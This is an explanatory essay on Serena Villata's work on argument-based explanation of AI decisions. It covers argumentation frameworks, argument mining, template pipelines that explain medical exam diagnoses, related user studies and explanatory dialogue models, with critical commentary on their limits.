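# Serena Villata on explaining AI decisions through argument and dialogue

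## Villata's case for explaining AI decisions with arguments

Serena Villata is a computer scientist at the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research. She works on computational argumentation, the study of how machines can find arguments in text, weigh them against each other and produce new ones. She received her doctorate from the University of Turin in 2010, according to her profile in The Conversation. She is now a research director at the CNRS, scientific director of 3IA Côte d'Azur (an interdisciplinary institute for AI) and head of the MARIANNE team at Inria, the French research institute for computer science. Her biography on 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Chairholder* page lists the material she studies as legal and medical texts, political debates, and abusive language and disinformation on social networks. She does most of this research with others, especially her colleague Elena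 Cabrio.

Villata's central claim is that an AI system should justify its decisions with arguments in ordinary language, and that the people affected should be able to question them. Many of these decisions come from a classifier, a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a diagnosis to a case or "hateful" to a message. The doctor or the author of the message then gets the label without a reason for it. Villata wants the system to give its reasons for the label and against the alternatives.

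### Which arguments stand

In this field, an argument is a claim together with the premises offered for it. *Toward Artificial Argumentation* (Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues, 2017), a review Villata wrote with eight co-authors, formally defines an argument as a pair (Φ, α), where α is the claim and Φ is a set of statements from a knowledge base that logically entails α. One argument attacks another when their claims contradict each other, or when the claim of one contradicts a premise or assumption of the other. Support is the opposite relation, in which one argument backs another. It is vaguer than attack, and the review allows several quite different readings of it.

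In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed to ignore the content of arguments and look only at which arguments attack which. His argumentation framework is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is a set of attacks between them. A group of arguments can be accepted together if no member attacks another member, and if the group attacks every outside argument that attacks a member. The second condition allows an argument to be accepted despite an attack when another member of the group attacks the attacker.

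In her lecture slides *Analysing arguments from political debates*, Villata (2023) illustrates this with two journalists. Paul says that a piece of information is important, so they must publish it (a). Mary answers that it is private information about someone who does not want it published (b). Paul replies that this person is the Prime Minister, so the information is not private (c). Here A = {a, b, c}, and R contains two attacks, b on a and c on b. Nothing attacks c, so it stands and defeats b. Since b is the only attacker of a, a also stands, and the journalists publish. If Mary then replied that the information concerns the Prime Minister's child, and this attacked c and went unanswered, c would fall, b would stand again and a would be rejected, reversing the decision.

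The 2017 review gives a medical example. A patient has hypertension, which is equally a reason to prescribe diuretics and a reason to prescribe beta blockers. These two arguments attack each other because giving one treatment precludes the other. With only these arguments, a credulous reasoner may accept either one, while a sceptical reasoner accepts neither. A third argument is that the patient has emphysema, which is a contraindication for beta blockers. It attacks the argument for beta blockers and nothing attacks it, so the argument for diuretics is accepted.

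This framework is attractive for explaining AI decisions because its computation can be read as an explanation. In the medical example, diuretics are chosen because the patient has hypertension, and beta blockers are ruled out because the patient has emphysema. But the framework takes its arguments as given, so it doesn't check whether the patient really has emphysema or account for objections that nobody entered. It can also be computationally hard to use. Deciding whether an argument belongs to every one of the largest sets of arguments that can be accepted together is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a complexity class that theorists generally believe to be harder than NP. Researchers have therefore built specialised solvers, 18 of which entered the first international competition in 2015.

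Argument mining turns prose into an argumentation framework by automatically detecting claims, premises and the relations between them. The software first finds the arguments in a text and marks where they begin and end, then predicts which ones attack or support others. Villata stresses in her slides, in capitals, that this is not opinion mining. Opinion mining can detect that a reviewer dislikes a camera, while argument mining looks for the reviewer's reasons.

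The second step is hard even for people. Atkinson and colleagues analyse an online exchange about random breath tests, in which one participant opposes testing ordinary drivers but first grants that randomly testing employees does not invade their privacy. They mark this as support for the other side, but concede that it could just as well be a persuasive move meant to strengthen the participant's own case.

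Villata's 2023 slides show how difficult it is to identify arguments and how they relate. Her group annotated televised debates from US presidential campaigns between 1960 and 2016, marking 29,521 claims and premises and 25,012 relations between them. When three annotators independently marked the same 19 debates, their agreement on the claims and premises had a kappa of 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The trained software reached an F1 score (a combined measure of how much it finds and how often it is right, with a maximum of 1) of 0.79 for finding and classifying claims and premises, but only 0.60 for relations. Attacks made up about 15% of the relations. Dung's frameworks use only attacks to determine which arguments are accepted, so they depend on the relations, which the software identifies less accurately than the claims and premises.

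### From an opportunity to a "mandatory element"

Villata turned these tools into a programme in *Artificial Argumentation for Humans* (2018), a position paper for the early-career track of IJCAI, a major international AI conference. She starts from the growing public worry about AI's social, economic and legal effects, and concludes that design principles and automated methods for "transparent intelligent machine deliberation" are highly desirable. She then goes further, saying she believes that argumentation, which pervades intelligent human behaviour, is "a mandatory element to conceive autonomous artificial machines" that can use it in their cognitive tasks.

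Much of this comes from the joint article of the year before, some of it nearly word for word. Its nine authors had already written that argumentation matters for handling conflicting beliefs, assumptions, opinions and goals, that it pervades intelligent behaviour, and that one might conceive artificial agents that exploit it. They called it an opportunity, while Villata added the word "mandatory" and the link to public concern about AI. The 2017 review covers law, medicine, e-government and debating systems, but has no section on explaining a machine's decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Society to Analyse Human Arguments*, Villata (2023) repeated the "mandatory element" sentence without the "I believe". She cites the 2017 article there for the idea of artificial argumentation, which she describes as formal argumentation combined with human arguments mined from text.

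Taken literally, the sentence is nearly circular, since it means that argumentation is mandatory for machines that use argumentation. It has two more interesting possible readings.

One reading of "mandatory" is that a machine cannot act competently on its own without arguing. The 2017 review's premises are that robust intelligent systems have to cope with incomplete and inconsistent information, and that people do so largely by weighing arguments and counterarguments. But a machine might cope in some other way, and developments since then have made the claim less plausible. Neural networks handle conflicting evidence statistically, and the systems that have advanced most since 2018 owe their abilities to training on vast amounts of data, without an argumentation framework.

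The other reading, which ties the word to the transparency she asks for in the same abstract, is more convincing. A machine that has to answer "why this and not that?" will have to give claims, premises and replies to objections. On this reading, it doesn't matter much how the machine reached its decision, as long as the arguments it gives are the real grounds for it, which is the difficult condition to meet.

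Capsule, a 1990s prototype covered in the 2017 review, meets the proviso. It helped family doctors choose between equivalent drugs. It went through the patient's record and a standard database, and built arguments for and against each drug from the patient's stated preferences, past reactions, possible interactions and cost. In a trial with 42 clinicians and 36 simulated cases, it improved the quality of prescribing and compliance with guidelines. The arguments doctors saw were the ones the program had based its advice on. With a neural classifier there is no such guarantee, and someone has to produce the argument separately.

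### What a good explanation contains

In July 2019 Villata took up a research chair at 3IA Côte d'Azur called "Artificial Argumentation for Humans", which is also the title of her position paper. Her goal for the chair is to develop machines that communicate with people, collaborate with them and augment them more effectively. To do this, she writes, machines must understand human language, emotions, intentions and behaviour, interact at multiple scales, and "be able to explain their decisions".

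By March 2022, Villata had made explaining machine decisions the first task of argumentation technology. In *Towards Natural Language Explanatory Argument Generation*, a talk in Toulouse, Villata (2022) describes this task as interactively explaining why a machine decided as it did, taking the user's feedback into account. The talk's subtitle is "Achieved Results (a few) and Open Challenges (many)", and she lists her criteria for a high-quality explanation among the challenges.

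The patient with hypertension illustrates what Villata asks of an explanation. It should be at the right level of generality. "Some drugs don't suit some patients" is too vague, and a printout of every lung measurement is too detailed. The explanation should refer to the specific elements that contributed to the decision, here the hypertension and the emphysema. It should consist of analytic statements, by which she means arguments. It should draw on additional knowledge where needed, since the fact that emphysema rules out beta blockers is in a medical reference work, not the patient's file. It should use examples, perhaps from the data behind the prediction. It should also give evidence on the rejected hypotheses, so that the doctor learns why beta blockers were unsuitable as well as why diuretics were suitable. She adds that the explanation should be clearly interpretable "and possibly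 convincing".

She compares her approach with four kinds of explanation from the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency: analytic statements in natural language, visualisations that highlight parts of the raw data, specific example cases, and rejections of the alternatives. She describes the last two as hard. To support a choice by example, the system needs several cases. To reject alternatives, it needs arguments about the rejected options, which someone has to write or generate because a label for the correct answer does not supply them.

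Villata favors arguments over a list of the factors that mattered, drawing on the philosopher Ralph Johnson's view that arguments must be "manifestly" rational as well as rational. The people taking part should be able to see for themselves why each step follows. An argument shows how emphysema bears on the choice of drug, which a list of weighted factors doesn't, though the list may be accurate. The reader can then object to a specific step. For this reason, Villata treats explanation as an exchange, in which a user's questions can lead to contesting the decision itself.

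Two of her criteria, faithfulness and plausibility, can conflict. An explanation is faithful if it names the elements that really contributed to the decision and plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and it can easily be one without the other. In the same talk, Villata says that the link between the internal states of a neural network and the justification of its output "is not well studied", which she gives as one motive for ANTIDOTE, a European project on explaining medical diagnoses. So in 2022 she was asking for explanations that cite the elements behind a decision, while acknowledging that there was no well-tested way to identify them in neural networks, the most important class of systems.

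She cites no user study to support the criteria. Her list of open problems includes how to evaluate explanatory dialogues. She ends the list by asking whether these explanations are actually for humans, and says that if they are, researchers need human feedback.

### Explanation and trust

Villata co-wrote *Ethics by Design* (Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues, 2018) with 18 other people, and the paper grew out of a workshop day in October 2017. It offers trust as a reason to want explanations even from a system that is usually right, reporting the argument that people's willingness to trust autonomous systems depends to a large extent on whether those systems can explain what they did. The paper mentions an engineers' proposal for a "why-did-you-do-that button" on robots and argues that methods for inspecting algorithms and for questioning a system about its reasoning should be a priority in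 AI.

Under their definition of accountability, a system must explain and justify its decisions to its users, and the decisions must be "derivable from, and explained by, the decision-making algorithms used". A persuasive story composed afterwards would not meet this definition. They also argue that machines should routinely explain their decisions, because this helps their makers improve them when they go wrong. We rarely ask people to explain how they reached a decision, and when we do, it is mostly to assign liability. Responsibility for a system stays with the humans who design, deploy and use it.

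The paper credits contributions by name to nine of its authors, but Villata is not one of them, so it is fair to say only that she endorsed the position. The position also has little evidence behind it. To connect explanation with trust, the authors cite an argument in an earlier workshop paper and report no experiment of their own. More trust is also good only when the system is trustworthy. An explanation is valuable if it helps a doctor rely on a sound diagnosis and doubt an unsound one, but a fluent enough explanation might raise confidence in both.

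In her own statements, Villata tends to apply "trustworthy" to arguments rather than to machines. One of her talks, announced by Université Côte d'Azur, is titled *The Long Road to Trustworthy Natural Language Argumentation*. In the abstract of her June 2026 keynote, *From Whispers to Structures*, Villata (2026) describes assessing the trustworthiness of natural language arguments as a key challenge, and the method she presents is the automatic detection of fallacies in political debates. One example in her 2023 slides, labelled "correlation thus causation", is from 1960, when Richard Nixon reminded John F. Kennedy that three Democratic presidents, and no Republican, had led the country into war in the previous fifty years.

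The two kinds of trust are connected. If AI systems explain their decisions with arguments, those arguments can be as fallacious as Nixon's, so users need some protection. A fallacy detector would help, but it would not be enough, because an argument can be free of fallacies and still have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

### From the laboratory to the committees

Villata's public roles began soon after the chair. In December 2019 she joined France's national pilot committee for digital ethics, an experimental body of experts from several disciplines, and in October 2020 she joined the scientific and ethical committee of the national cancer institute's data platform. In an interview in CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*, from November 2026, she says that she joined the pilot committee because her research had always been multidisciplinary and connected with law. In 2025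 she joined the consultative committee on digital ethics, where she continues that work. That year she also joined the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, or CIANum, which advises the government on AI and digital technology. 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Serena Villata appointed member of the Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) dates the appointment to 23 July and describes a panel of 15 members. Villata says that the council's purpose is to inform public debate, and that her place on it follows from her work on language processing, including hate speech, cyberbullying and propaganda.

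In February 2026 the minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, asked the council to set up a commission on generative AI and human vulnerabilities, with particular attention to minors. Villata co-chaired it with Amine Benyamina and Raphaël Gaillard, both professors of psychiatry. The six other members included a neuropsychologist, two law professors and an economist. The commission held 55 hearings and published its report, with 18 recommendations, on 10 November 2026. The findings are the commission's and can't be taken as Villata's own views.

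The CIANum report gives opaque decisions only one subsection of about two pages, whose title refers to users subject to the "opacité décisionnelle" (decision-making opacity) of generative AI. It is in a part called "when AI chooses for us", on the loss of autonomy and the decline of critical thinking, and follows a subsection on people handing over more and more choices to these tools. So the commission presents opacity as making delegation worse, because people cannot see how the system chooses for them.

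The neighbouring topics get more space. Cognitive delegation, where people leave their thinking to the machine, gets about three pages, and the delegation of choices another two. Emotional engagement gets about sixteen, covering flattery, human-like design, mental health, AI toys, attachment and isolation. The council's own summary, Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher*, has the same emphasis. It lists a growing "cognitive debt", emotional dependence, and online violence such as deepfakes as the three main risks to users, and does not include opacity. Xinhua's *French experts recommend tighter regulation of generative AI* (2026) highlights recommendations for strict limits on flattery and human-like design, a multidisciplinary risk assessment before consumer systems reach the market, AI education from an early age, and a rapid-response protocol against disinformation,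 but not for a right to an explanation.

Villata has spent years arguing that machines should give reasons. The report she co-chaired may seem at odds with that work, but I think its subject explains most of the difference.

A diagnostic classifier gives a label without reasons, whereas a consumer chatbot will give long explanations for almost anything on request. The council's summary describes such applications as very persuasive. Their users are more likely to accept explanations too easily than to lack them, so giving them the "possibly convincing" explanations described in the Toulouse talk is as much a risk as a goal.

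## Written arguments for medical diagnoses

Most of Villata's work on explaining diagnoses is part of the European project ANTIDOTE, which Cabrio coordinated from Université Côte d'Azur. The other partners were the University of the Basque Country, Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Italy, KU Leuven in Belgium and Universidade Nova de Lisboa in Portugal. In her Toulouse slides, Villata says the general objective is a single framework that jointly learns clinical predictions and the arguments for them, and that clinicians can then question.

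The ambitious part is learning the prediction and its explanation together, instead of adding the explanation afterwards. *HiTZ@Antidote* (Agerri, Alonso and colleagues, 2023) sets out the partners' plan. One model would predict the disease codes for a clinical case, another would select arguments for and against, and a third would present them to a student clinician. KU Leuven led the work on joint prediction and justification, which included finding the terms in the case that drive the network's decision. Université Côte d'Azur led the work on the arguments. The Basque team led the evaluation, in which medical students were to judge whether the reasons were acceptable, relevant and sufficient.

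The diagnosis systems that Villata's group later published are more modest. They take the correct diagnosis as input and write the argument for it.

### The pericarditis case

In her slides, Villata works through an exam question about a 37-year-old woman who has had chest pain on and off for three days. The pain is worse when she breathes in, and she had a respiratory infection ten days ago. Her temperature, pulse and blood pressure are normal and her lungs are clear, but her heart makes a scratching sound, called a rub, when it contracts. Her electrocardiogram shows "diffuse, upwardly concave ST-segment elevation", meaning that one part of the trace is raised across many of the leads. The options are acute pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism and four others. The answer is pericarditis, which the expert explains in a single line by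 pointing to the friction rub and the diffuse, low-grade ST elevation.

To write this argument automatically, a program first splits the case into separate findings. Villata marks 16, including the clear lungs and the cough medicine the woman took. Most of these don't support the diagnosis, so Villata proposes choosing among them with a knowledge graph, a database that links diseases to their signs. Matching the findings against the signs linked to pericarditis should leave the rub and the ST elevation, which become the premises. The finished argument is that the patient has pericarditis because there is a rub during systole and the electrocardiogram shows concave ST elevation.

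This is close to the expert's version but omits the word "diffuse". The slides split the electrocardiogram finding in the middle, leaving "diffuse" attached to the normal heart rhythm. A heart attack can also raise the ST segment, but usually only in the leads that face the damaged part of the heart. A diffuse rise is therefore one of the best reasons for choosing pericarditis over a heart attack, and an argument against a heart attack would need to include it.

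Villata's slides end before she rejects the other six options. She also does not say what to do when the explanation is not "contained" in the evidence. Her group addresses both problems in its next two papers.

### From exam question to argument

Santiago Marro, Benjamin Molinet, Cabrio and Villata built a working version of this method in *Natural Language Explanatory Arguments for Correct and Incorrect Diagnoses of Clinical Cases* (Marro et al., 2023) and extended it in *Explanatory argumentation in natural language for correct and incorrect medical diagnoses* (Molinet et al., 2024). They started with 12,723 US medical licensing questions and selected the 314 clinical cases that ask for the most likely diagnosis. Three annotators with a background in computational linguistics marked the symptoms, test results and other details. A clinician who checked 30 of the cases found 98% of the labels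 correct.

The pipeline starts by finding symptoms and test results in the case text. The best model for this, SciBERT, reached an F1 score of 0.82 on symptoms alone. The paper reports 0.86 for symptom detection, but that is an average over all the labels, including easy ones such as the patient's age group.

The 2024 version then uses a table of normal ranges to translate test results into medical terms, so that a platelet count of 20,000 becomes "thrombocytopenia" (too few platelets). ChatGPT drafted the table, and a doctor who checked the entries for 50 kinds of test found the draft 78% accurate and corrected it.

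Next, the program looks up each symptom in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a database that lists the symptoms of diseases and often how common each one is. This is hard because exam cases tend to use everyday language ("shortness of breath") where the ontology has a technical term ("dyspnea"). The program represents the symptom as a vector S, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and the surrounding text as a vector C. It then compares C + S with C + T for each of the ontology's 10,319 terms T, and picks the term that gives the closest match. In a test on 162 symptoms from 23 cases, the best model had the right term among its top five for 70% of symptoms with the context and 53% without it. But an explanation has to use one term, and the top choice was right only 56% of the time.

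Finally, the program fills in templates. The "why" template gives the diagnosis and lists the patient's matching symptoms, noting any found in at least 80% of people with the disease. The "why not" template rejects an alternative diagnosis because the patient lacks its typical symptoms. Molinet and colleagues chose templates over a large language model to avoid hallucinations.

Their main example is a 34-year-old woman with fever, headache, confusion, jaundice, small spots of bleeding under the skin (petechiae) and very few platelets. She has thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura (TTP), a disorder in which small clots form throughout the body and use up the platelets. The program's argument for TTP sensibly includes her headache, fever, confusion and low platelets. But it also includes "decreased serum creatinine" beside her value of 3.0 mg/dL, which is more than twice the normal upper limit.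 The argument also presents her jaundice as reticulocytosis, an excess of young red blood cells. The destruction of red cells can cause both, but they are different findings. The templates kept the program from inventing symptoms freely, but not from stating bad matches confidently.

The argument against meningococcal meningitis has a different weakness. The program rejects the diagnosis because the patient doesn't show a stiff neck or several abnormalities of the spinal fluid. The lack of a stiff neck is a fair reason, since her neurological examination found nothing else wrong. But nothing in the case suggests that anyone tested her spinal fluid. The program treats a symptom that nobody looked for as absent. A doctor who followed this reasoning could dismiss meningitis without doing the test that would reveal it.

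### An argument for either answer

If someone entered meningitis as the correct answer by mistake, the program would still generate an argument that the patient has meningitis. It would put petechiae, fever and headache in the "why" template, because they are symptoms of meningitis too. It would then reject TTP because the case doesn't mention arrhythmia or generalized muscle weakness, both very frequent in TTP. When TTP is marked as correct, the program uses a third template to list these missing symptoms and suggest that they "could be found in the findings of the clinical case", rather than counting them against the diagnosis.

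The correct diagnosis comes from the answer key, not from an AI, so the pipeline does not explain how an AI reached it. The pipeline also does not weigh the arguments for TTP and meningitis against each other to compute which of them stands, as an argumentation framework would.

This design is reasonable for teaching. Marro and colleagues state that the main goal is "not to identify the correct answer" but to explain why one answer is correct and the others are not. Teachers with an answer key do the same, and residents have to learn to justify a diagnosis as well as make one. But if a hospital connected the pipeline to a diagnostic classifier and entered the classifier's output as the correct answer, the pipeline would write much the same kind of argument for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one, provided a few symptoms matched. Both papers begin with the opacity of AI systems, which makes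 this use easy to imagine, but neither tests it.

### Learning from the arguments doctors write

Templates allow only the kinds of argument their designers thought of. The alternative is to learn from arguments doctors have written, which requires argument mining on medical text.

The group had started with published summaries of clinical trials, for Tobias Mayer's doctorate. By 2022 the collection held 4,073 components (2,808 pieces of evidence and 1,265 claims) and 2,601 relations between them. The software reached an F1 score of 0.87 for components and 0.68 for relations. *Medical Argument Mining* (2025) reports a similar gap for a system that Stylianou and Vlahavas trained on the group's data in 2021, with 0.92 for components and 0.6 for relations. The paper itself recasts the relation task as judging whether one statement follows from another.

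One of Villata's examples, a trial of two glaucoma drugs, helps to show why relations are harder to identify than components. A program can often recognise a component from its wording alone. A sentence with percentages and a p-value is probably evidence, and one that begins "This study clearly showed" probably contains a claim. A relation depends on two components and what connects them. The evidence here is that pressure in the eye fell by 32% with latanoprost and 20% with dorzolamide, and the claim is that latanoprost works better. To connect them, a reader has to know that the treatment aims to lower pressure, which neither sentence mentions. There are also many more candidates to check, since ten components can form 90 ordered pairs, most of them unrelated. Attacks matter most for deciding which arguments to accept, but the trial summaries contain only 342 of them, about 13% of the relations.

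Explanations of exam answers are a better source of attacks, because their writers have to deal with the wrong options. Each year CasiMedicos, a group of volunteer Spanish doctors, writes explanations for the published questions and answers from Spain's exam for resident doctors. In *CasiMedicos-Arg* (2024), Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues, including Cabrio and Villata, turned 558 of these cases into a dataset in English, Spanish, French and Italian. Annotators labelled the English translation, software transferred the labels to the other languages, and native speakers corrected the results.

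The dataset contains 5,021 claims, 2,313 premises, 2,431 supports and 1,106 attacks, so attacks make up 31% of the relations. In one attack, a doctor grants that it is tempting to blame a patient's double vision on a muscle trapped in a fractured eye socket, then objects that a trapped muscle doesn't automatically stop working. The annotators reserved "premise" for observed facts about the patient and counted general medical knowledge as a claim, which is partly why there are so many claims. When they labelled the same 100 cases, their F1 agreement on complete passages was 0.77 for claims and 0.66 for premises.

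Most of the premises are in the case descriptions. The doctors' explanations contain only 470, fewer than one each on average. Doctors often rely on general knowledge or write something like "All the symptoms fall perfectly within the picture", leaving readers to work out which symptoms those are. Villata asks for explanations that refer to the specific elements behind a decision, but many of these doctors leave those elements out, and a system that learned to write like them would too.

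The doctors handle missing information better than the templates do. In one case, about a three-year-old girl with early breast development, the doctor notes that the question includes no hormone tests or measurement of the ovaries, and chooses regular check-ups. The program used to rule out meningitis could not add such a caveat.

Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, was the best baseline for finding components in the English text, with a score of 0.83. Multilingual BERT, an older model, scored 0.76. Training on all four languages at once helped most of the models, and Mistral then scored between 0.81 and 0.82 in Spanish, French and Italian. These were small models even in 2024, so newer ones would probably do better. Sviridova and colleagues give no baseline for relations, even though the dataset has more than 3,500 of them. They also write that existing methods of generating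 explanations "are not grounded on any argumentation model". This criticism comes shortly after they describe the pipeline by Molinet, Marro, Cabrio and Villata, two of whom are among Sviridova's co-authors.

### Judging the explanations

Even with good data, explanations are hard to score automatically because the same diagnosis can have several valid ones. *Ranking Over Scoring* (2024) raises this problem for medical arguments written by language models. In *On the Automatic Assessment of Natural Language Expert Explanations in Medicine*, Marro, Collias and colleagues (2023), again including Cabrio and Villata, tried scoring the individual reasons instead. Their method takes a clinical case, the correct diagnosis and a doctor's explanation, and scores each possible reason using the Human Phenotype Ontology. A symptom gains a point if it belongs to the correct disease and another if it is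 also common in that disease. It loses a point if the rejected diseases share it. A symptom that is common in a rejected disease but absent from the patient gains a point because it helps rule that disease out, as a stiff neck would for the woman with TTP.

The researchers applied the method to 206 CasiMedicos cases. Its great advantage is that anyone can check how a reason got its score. But it scores reasons that doctors gave for answers already in the answer key, and it has the same gaps as the ontology, which Marro, Molinet and colleagues had found to be especially bad for mental illness. The score also doesn't measure whether a reader understood the explanation.

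That requires asking readers, and both pipeline papers list an evaluation with medical residents as future work. Villata lists one later paper on the subject, the two-page *Assessing Argument-based Natural Language Explanations in Medical Text*, which she published with Molinet and Cabrio in 2025.

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), a team in Bielefeld and Bochum separate from Villata's group, tested explanations on eight practising physicians in Germany. Their study, *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, used their own system, so the results are relevant to Villata's general approach but not to her software.

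The task was to find out why a patient had briefly lost consciousness. The possible causes were an epileptic seizure, a faint and a psychogenic seizure, which looks like epilepsy but has psychological causes. The physicians read ten real cases, gave their own diagnosis and explanation for each, and then rated three short arguments from the system. One named two features that supported the diagnosis. Another described how the case would have had to differ for each alternative diagnosis to be more likely. The last gave two reasons for ruling out each alternative.

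The physicians rated the simple argument from supporting features as the most comprehensible and plausible. They found all three arguments rather incomplete, and most would not have used any of them to explain the case to a colleague. The two main reasons they gave in follow-up interviews were that they had no information about how reliable the system was or how certain its prediction was, and that it produced the same types of argument for every case, however simple or difficult.

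The physicians gave low ratings to explanations that ruled out alternatives, but they may have disliked the rigid format more than the type of reasoning. They often ruled out alternatives in their own explanations, though they tended to combine this with other points, for instance that the seizure was typical and that nothing suggested another diagnosis. If they disliked the reasoning itself, that would count against Villata's view that a good explanation includes evidence on the rejected hypotheses. Eight participants are too few to settle this. The study also measured opinions of the explanations, not whether they helped anyone notice a wrong diagnosis. The physicians had little need of help, since they all gave the correct diagnosis themselves in eight of the ten cases.

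Unlike the exam pipeline, this system explains a model's own prediction. The model is a Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of each diagnosis from the patient's symptoms and risk factors. For the argument from supporting features, the researchers used LIME, a method that makes small changes to the input to see which affect the prediction most. The argument includes the two most influential features, but if medical experts had not listed one of them as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential feature that was on the list. This makes the argument more plausible but less faithful. If the network relied on something irrelevant, the doctor will see a sensible reason instead and have no cause to doubt the diagnosis.

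## The dialogue between a doctor and a diagnostic AI

The physicians in the German study read and rated the system's arguments. Villata wants doctors to be able to answer back. In her Toulouse talk, she illustrated this with an "ideal" conversation between a teacher and a student about a 21-year-old man who fell on rough ground six weeks ago. His right leg has hurt since then, the pain got worse when he went back to playing football, and now he can't lift his foot.

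The teacher asks which diagnoses fit. The student names nine and immediately drops five because the illness has developed too slowly. The student then asks whether the man had a large skin wound at the start. He didn't, which rules out mucormycosis, a fungal infection that usually enters through a wound and affects people in poor health. An ultrasound shows the veins are open, so the student also rules out deep vein thrombosis. That leaves a skin infection caused by several kinds of bacteria and pyomyositis, a bacterial infection of the muscle. The student asks for the bacterial culture and settles on pyomyositis, which the teacher confirms.

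Both sides ask questions here, and the answers change what the student thinks next. But the student never explains how the culture result distinguishes between the last two candidates. Presumably it matters that only one species grew, but a doctor would want that stated. It's also unclear which part the AI should play, because the teacher already knows the answer and is testing the student, while in a real consultation nobody knows it beforehand.

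### From asking why to demanding reasons

In the same talk, Villata says the practical goal of an explanation is understanding. Someone accepts the diagnosis and wants to know why it holds. The model of explanatory dialogue that the philosopher Douglas Walton developed between 2004 and 2011 has the same goal. One person, the user, is puzzled by an anomaly, a fact that doesn't fit her expectations. She believes the other person, the explainer, understands it. They agree on their roles and on what they both already understand. She asks, the explainer answers, and she either accepts the answer or asks for more. The dialogue succeeds if it transfers understanding to her, which in practice means the explainer has dealt with all her questions and she has no more.

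ANTIDOTE aimed to give clinicians explanatory dialogues. Yet in *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine* (2024), Bodlović, Lewiński, Cabrio and Villata argue that Walton's model is not the best one for a doctor talking to a diagnostic AI. Villata was therefore criticising a goal she had presented two years earlier.

Their example is a real case from CasiMedicos, the Spanish doctors' project. A 32-year-old woman with cerebral palsy comes to the emergency department with dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. The doctor asks why she has these symptoms. The AI answers that she has autoimmune haemolytic anaemia, in which the immune system destroys red blood cells, associated with a respiratory infection. The doctor then asks why it isn't acute leukaemia, which would also explain the urine, fever and cough. When the AI replies that anaemia is the best explanation, the doctor asks what makes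 it better than leukaemia. The AI answers that anaemia explains all the symptoms, while leukaemia explains neither the absence of blasts (immature blood cells) in her blood nor the presence of a panagglutinin, an antibody that clumps red cells from almost any donor.

The conversation changes when the doctor brings up leukaemia. Until then, she takes the symptoms for granted and the diagnosis explains them. Once the diagnosis is in doubt, she still asks "why?", but she now wants the AI to justify the diagnosis from the symptoms.

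The AI's reply is an inference to the best explanation. Villata's slides list questions from John and Susan Josephson for testing such an inference. The questions are how clearly the hypothesis beats its rivals, how reliable the data are, whether anyone has considered all the plausible explanations, and how serious the consequences of being wrong would be. The AI only compares anaemia with leukaemia. It doesn't consider a third disease or the reliability of the blood tests.

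### Does the doctor want to understand?

Bodlović and colleagues first consider whether the doctor only needs the AI to clarify its technical terms. They conclude that clarification would help but wouldn't be enough, because she could understand every word and still not know whether the diagnosis is right.

They define understanding, following the philosopher Alison Hills, as control over an inference. Someone who understands why the woman has anaemia can also draw the right conclusions about similar patients and say what would follow if the facts were different. But the doctor wants to diagnose this patient, so it doesn't help her to know what the AI would have concluded if the woman had once been addicted to drugs or had night sweats.

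They concede that some what-if questions are useful. A doctor who can't say whether the diagnosis would change for a 62-year-old, or for someone without a fever, may also be unable to weigh the evidence about this woman. And to reject leukaemia, the doctor has to know what it would look like. They still regard this understanding as secondary, since it matters only for choosing the right diagnosis.

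The night sweats are a weak example, though, because the patient may develop them tomorrow, or may have them already without having been asked. Doctors usually work with incomplete facts, so a question about what would change the diagnosis is often about the actual patient.

Their next objection is that understanding is too permissive. On some philosophical accounts, people can understand something through a false theory, as physicists do with Newton's theory of gravity. A false diagnosis might then help a doctor understand real symptoms. Even if understanding requires true beliefs, someone can have it while ignoring relevant evidence. An AI that reaches the right diagnosis because it overlooked a misleading symptom can still pass on a correct understanding of the disease, even though its confidence was unjustified. I find this the most convincing of their objections because it shows what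 is wrong with Walton's test of success. A good enough story about the wrong disease could also leave the doctor with no more questions.

Bodlović and colleagues then complicate their own case by imagining an AI that is right about this woman but would be wrong about any other set of symptoms. It is right by luck, so by ordinary standards its diagnosis is unjustified. They suggest that the doctor might not care, since she has an accurate diagnosis with good medical grounds. They conclude that the primary goal is truth, and that understanding and justification are welcome as far as they serve it. They usually prefer to model the conversation as an inquiry, a joint search for an answer, and they consider even a critical discussion more suitable than an explanatory dialogue.

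The example of the lucky AI works only for someone who already knows that the diagnosis is right, and the doctor is asking because she doesn't. If she learned that the system failed on everyone else, she would have good reason to doubt it here too. Inquiry still seems the better model, because Walton's dialogue starts with an explainer who understands the anomaly, and a doctor can't assume that about an AI. In an inquiry, neither side has to know the answer at the start.

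The paper offers little evidence. The patient is real, but the authors wrote the conversation themselves and note that it could go differently. In *MedExpDial*, Zaninello and Magnini (2024) describe a pilot that uses a language model to generate explanatory dialogues from medical exam questions. Synthetic dialogues may help train software, but they can't show what doctors want to know.

### What happens when the doctor disputes a finding

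Bodlović and colleagues' example illustrates an argumentation framework well, though they don't turn it into one themselves. It can be represented with four arguments: the patient has anaemia, she has leukaemia, her blood contains no blasts, and it contains a panagglutinin. The leukaemia argument attacks the anaemia argument, and each of the two findings attacks the leukaemia argument. Nothing attacks the findings, so we reject the leukaemia argument and accept the anaemia argument.

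The doctor might object that the blood film was too poor to rule out blasts. That defeats one finding, but the panagglutinin still defeats leukaemia, so anaemia remains the diagnosis. If she adds that the antibody test used another patient's sample, she defeats the other finding too. Nothing then defeats leukaemia, and the framework rejects anaemia.

This last result is too strong, since the doctor has only removed two reasons against leukaemia. It arises because leukaemia attacks anaemia but not the other way round. If they attacked each other, the first two results would stay the same, but after both objections a sceptical reasoner would accept neither diagnosis. It would then be sensible to repeat the tests.

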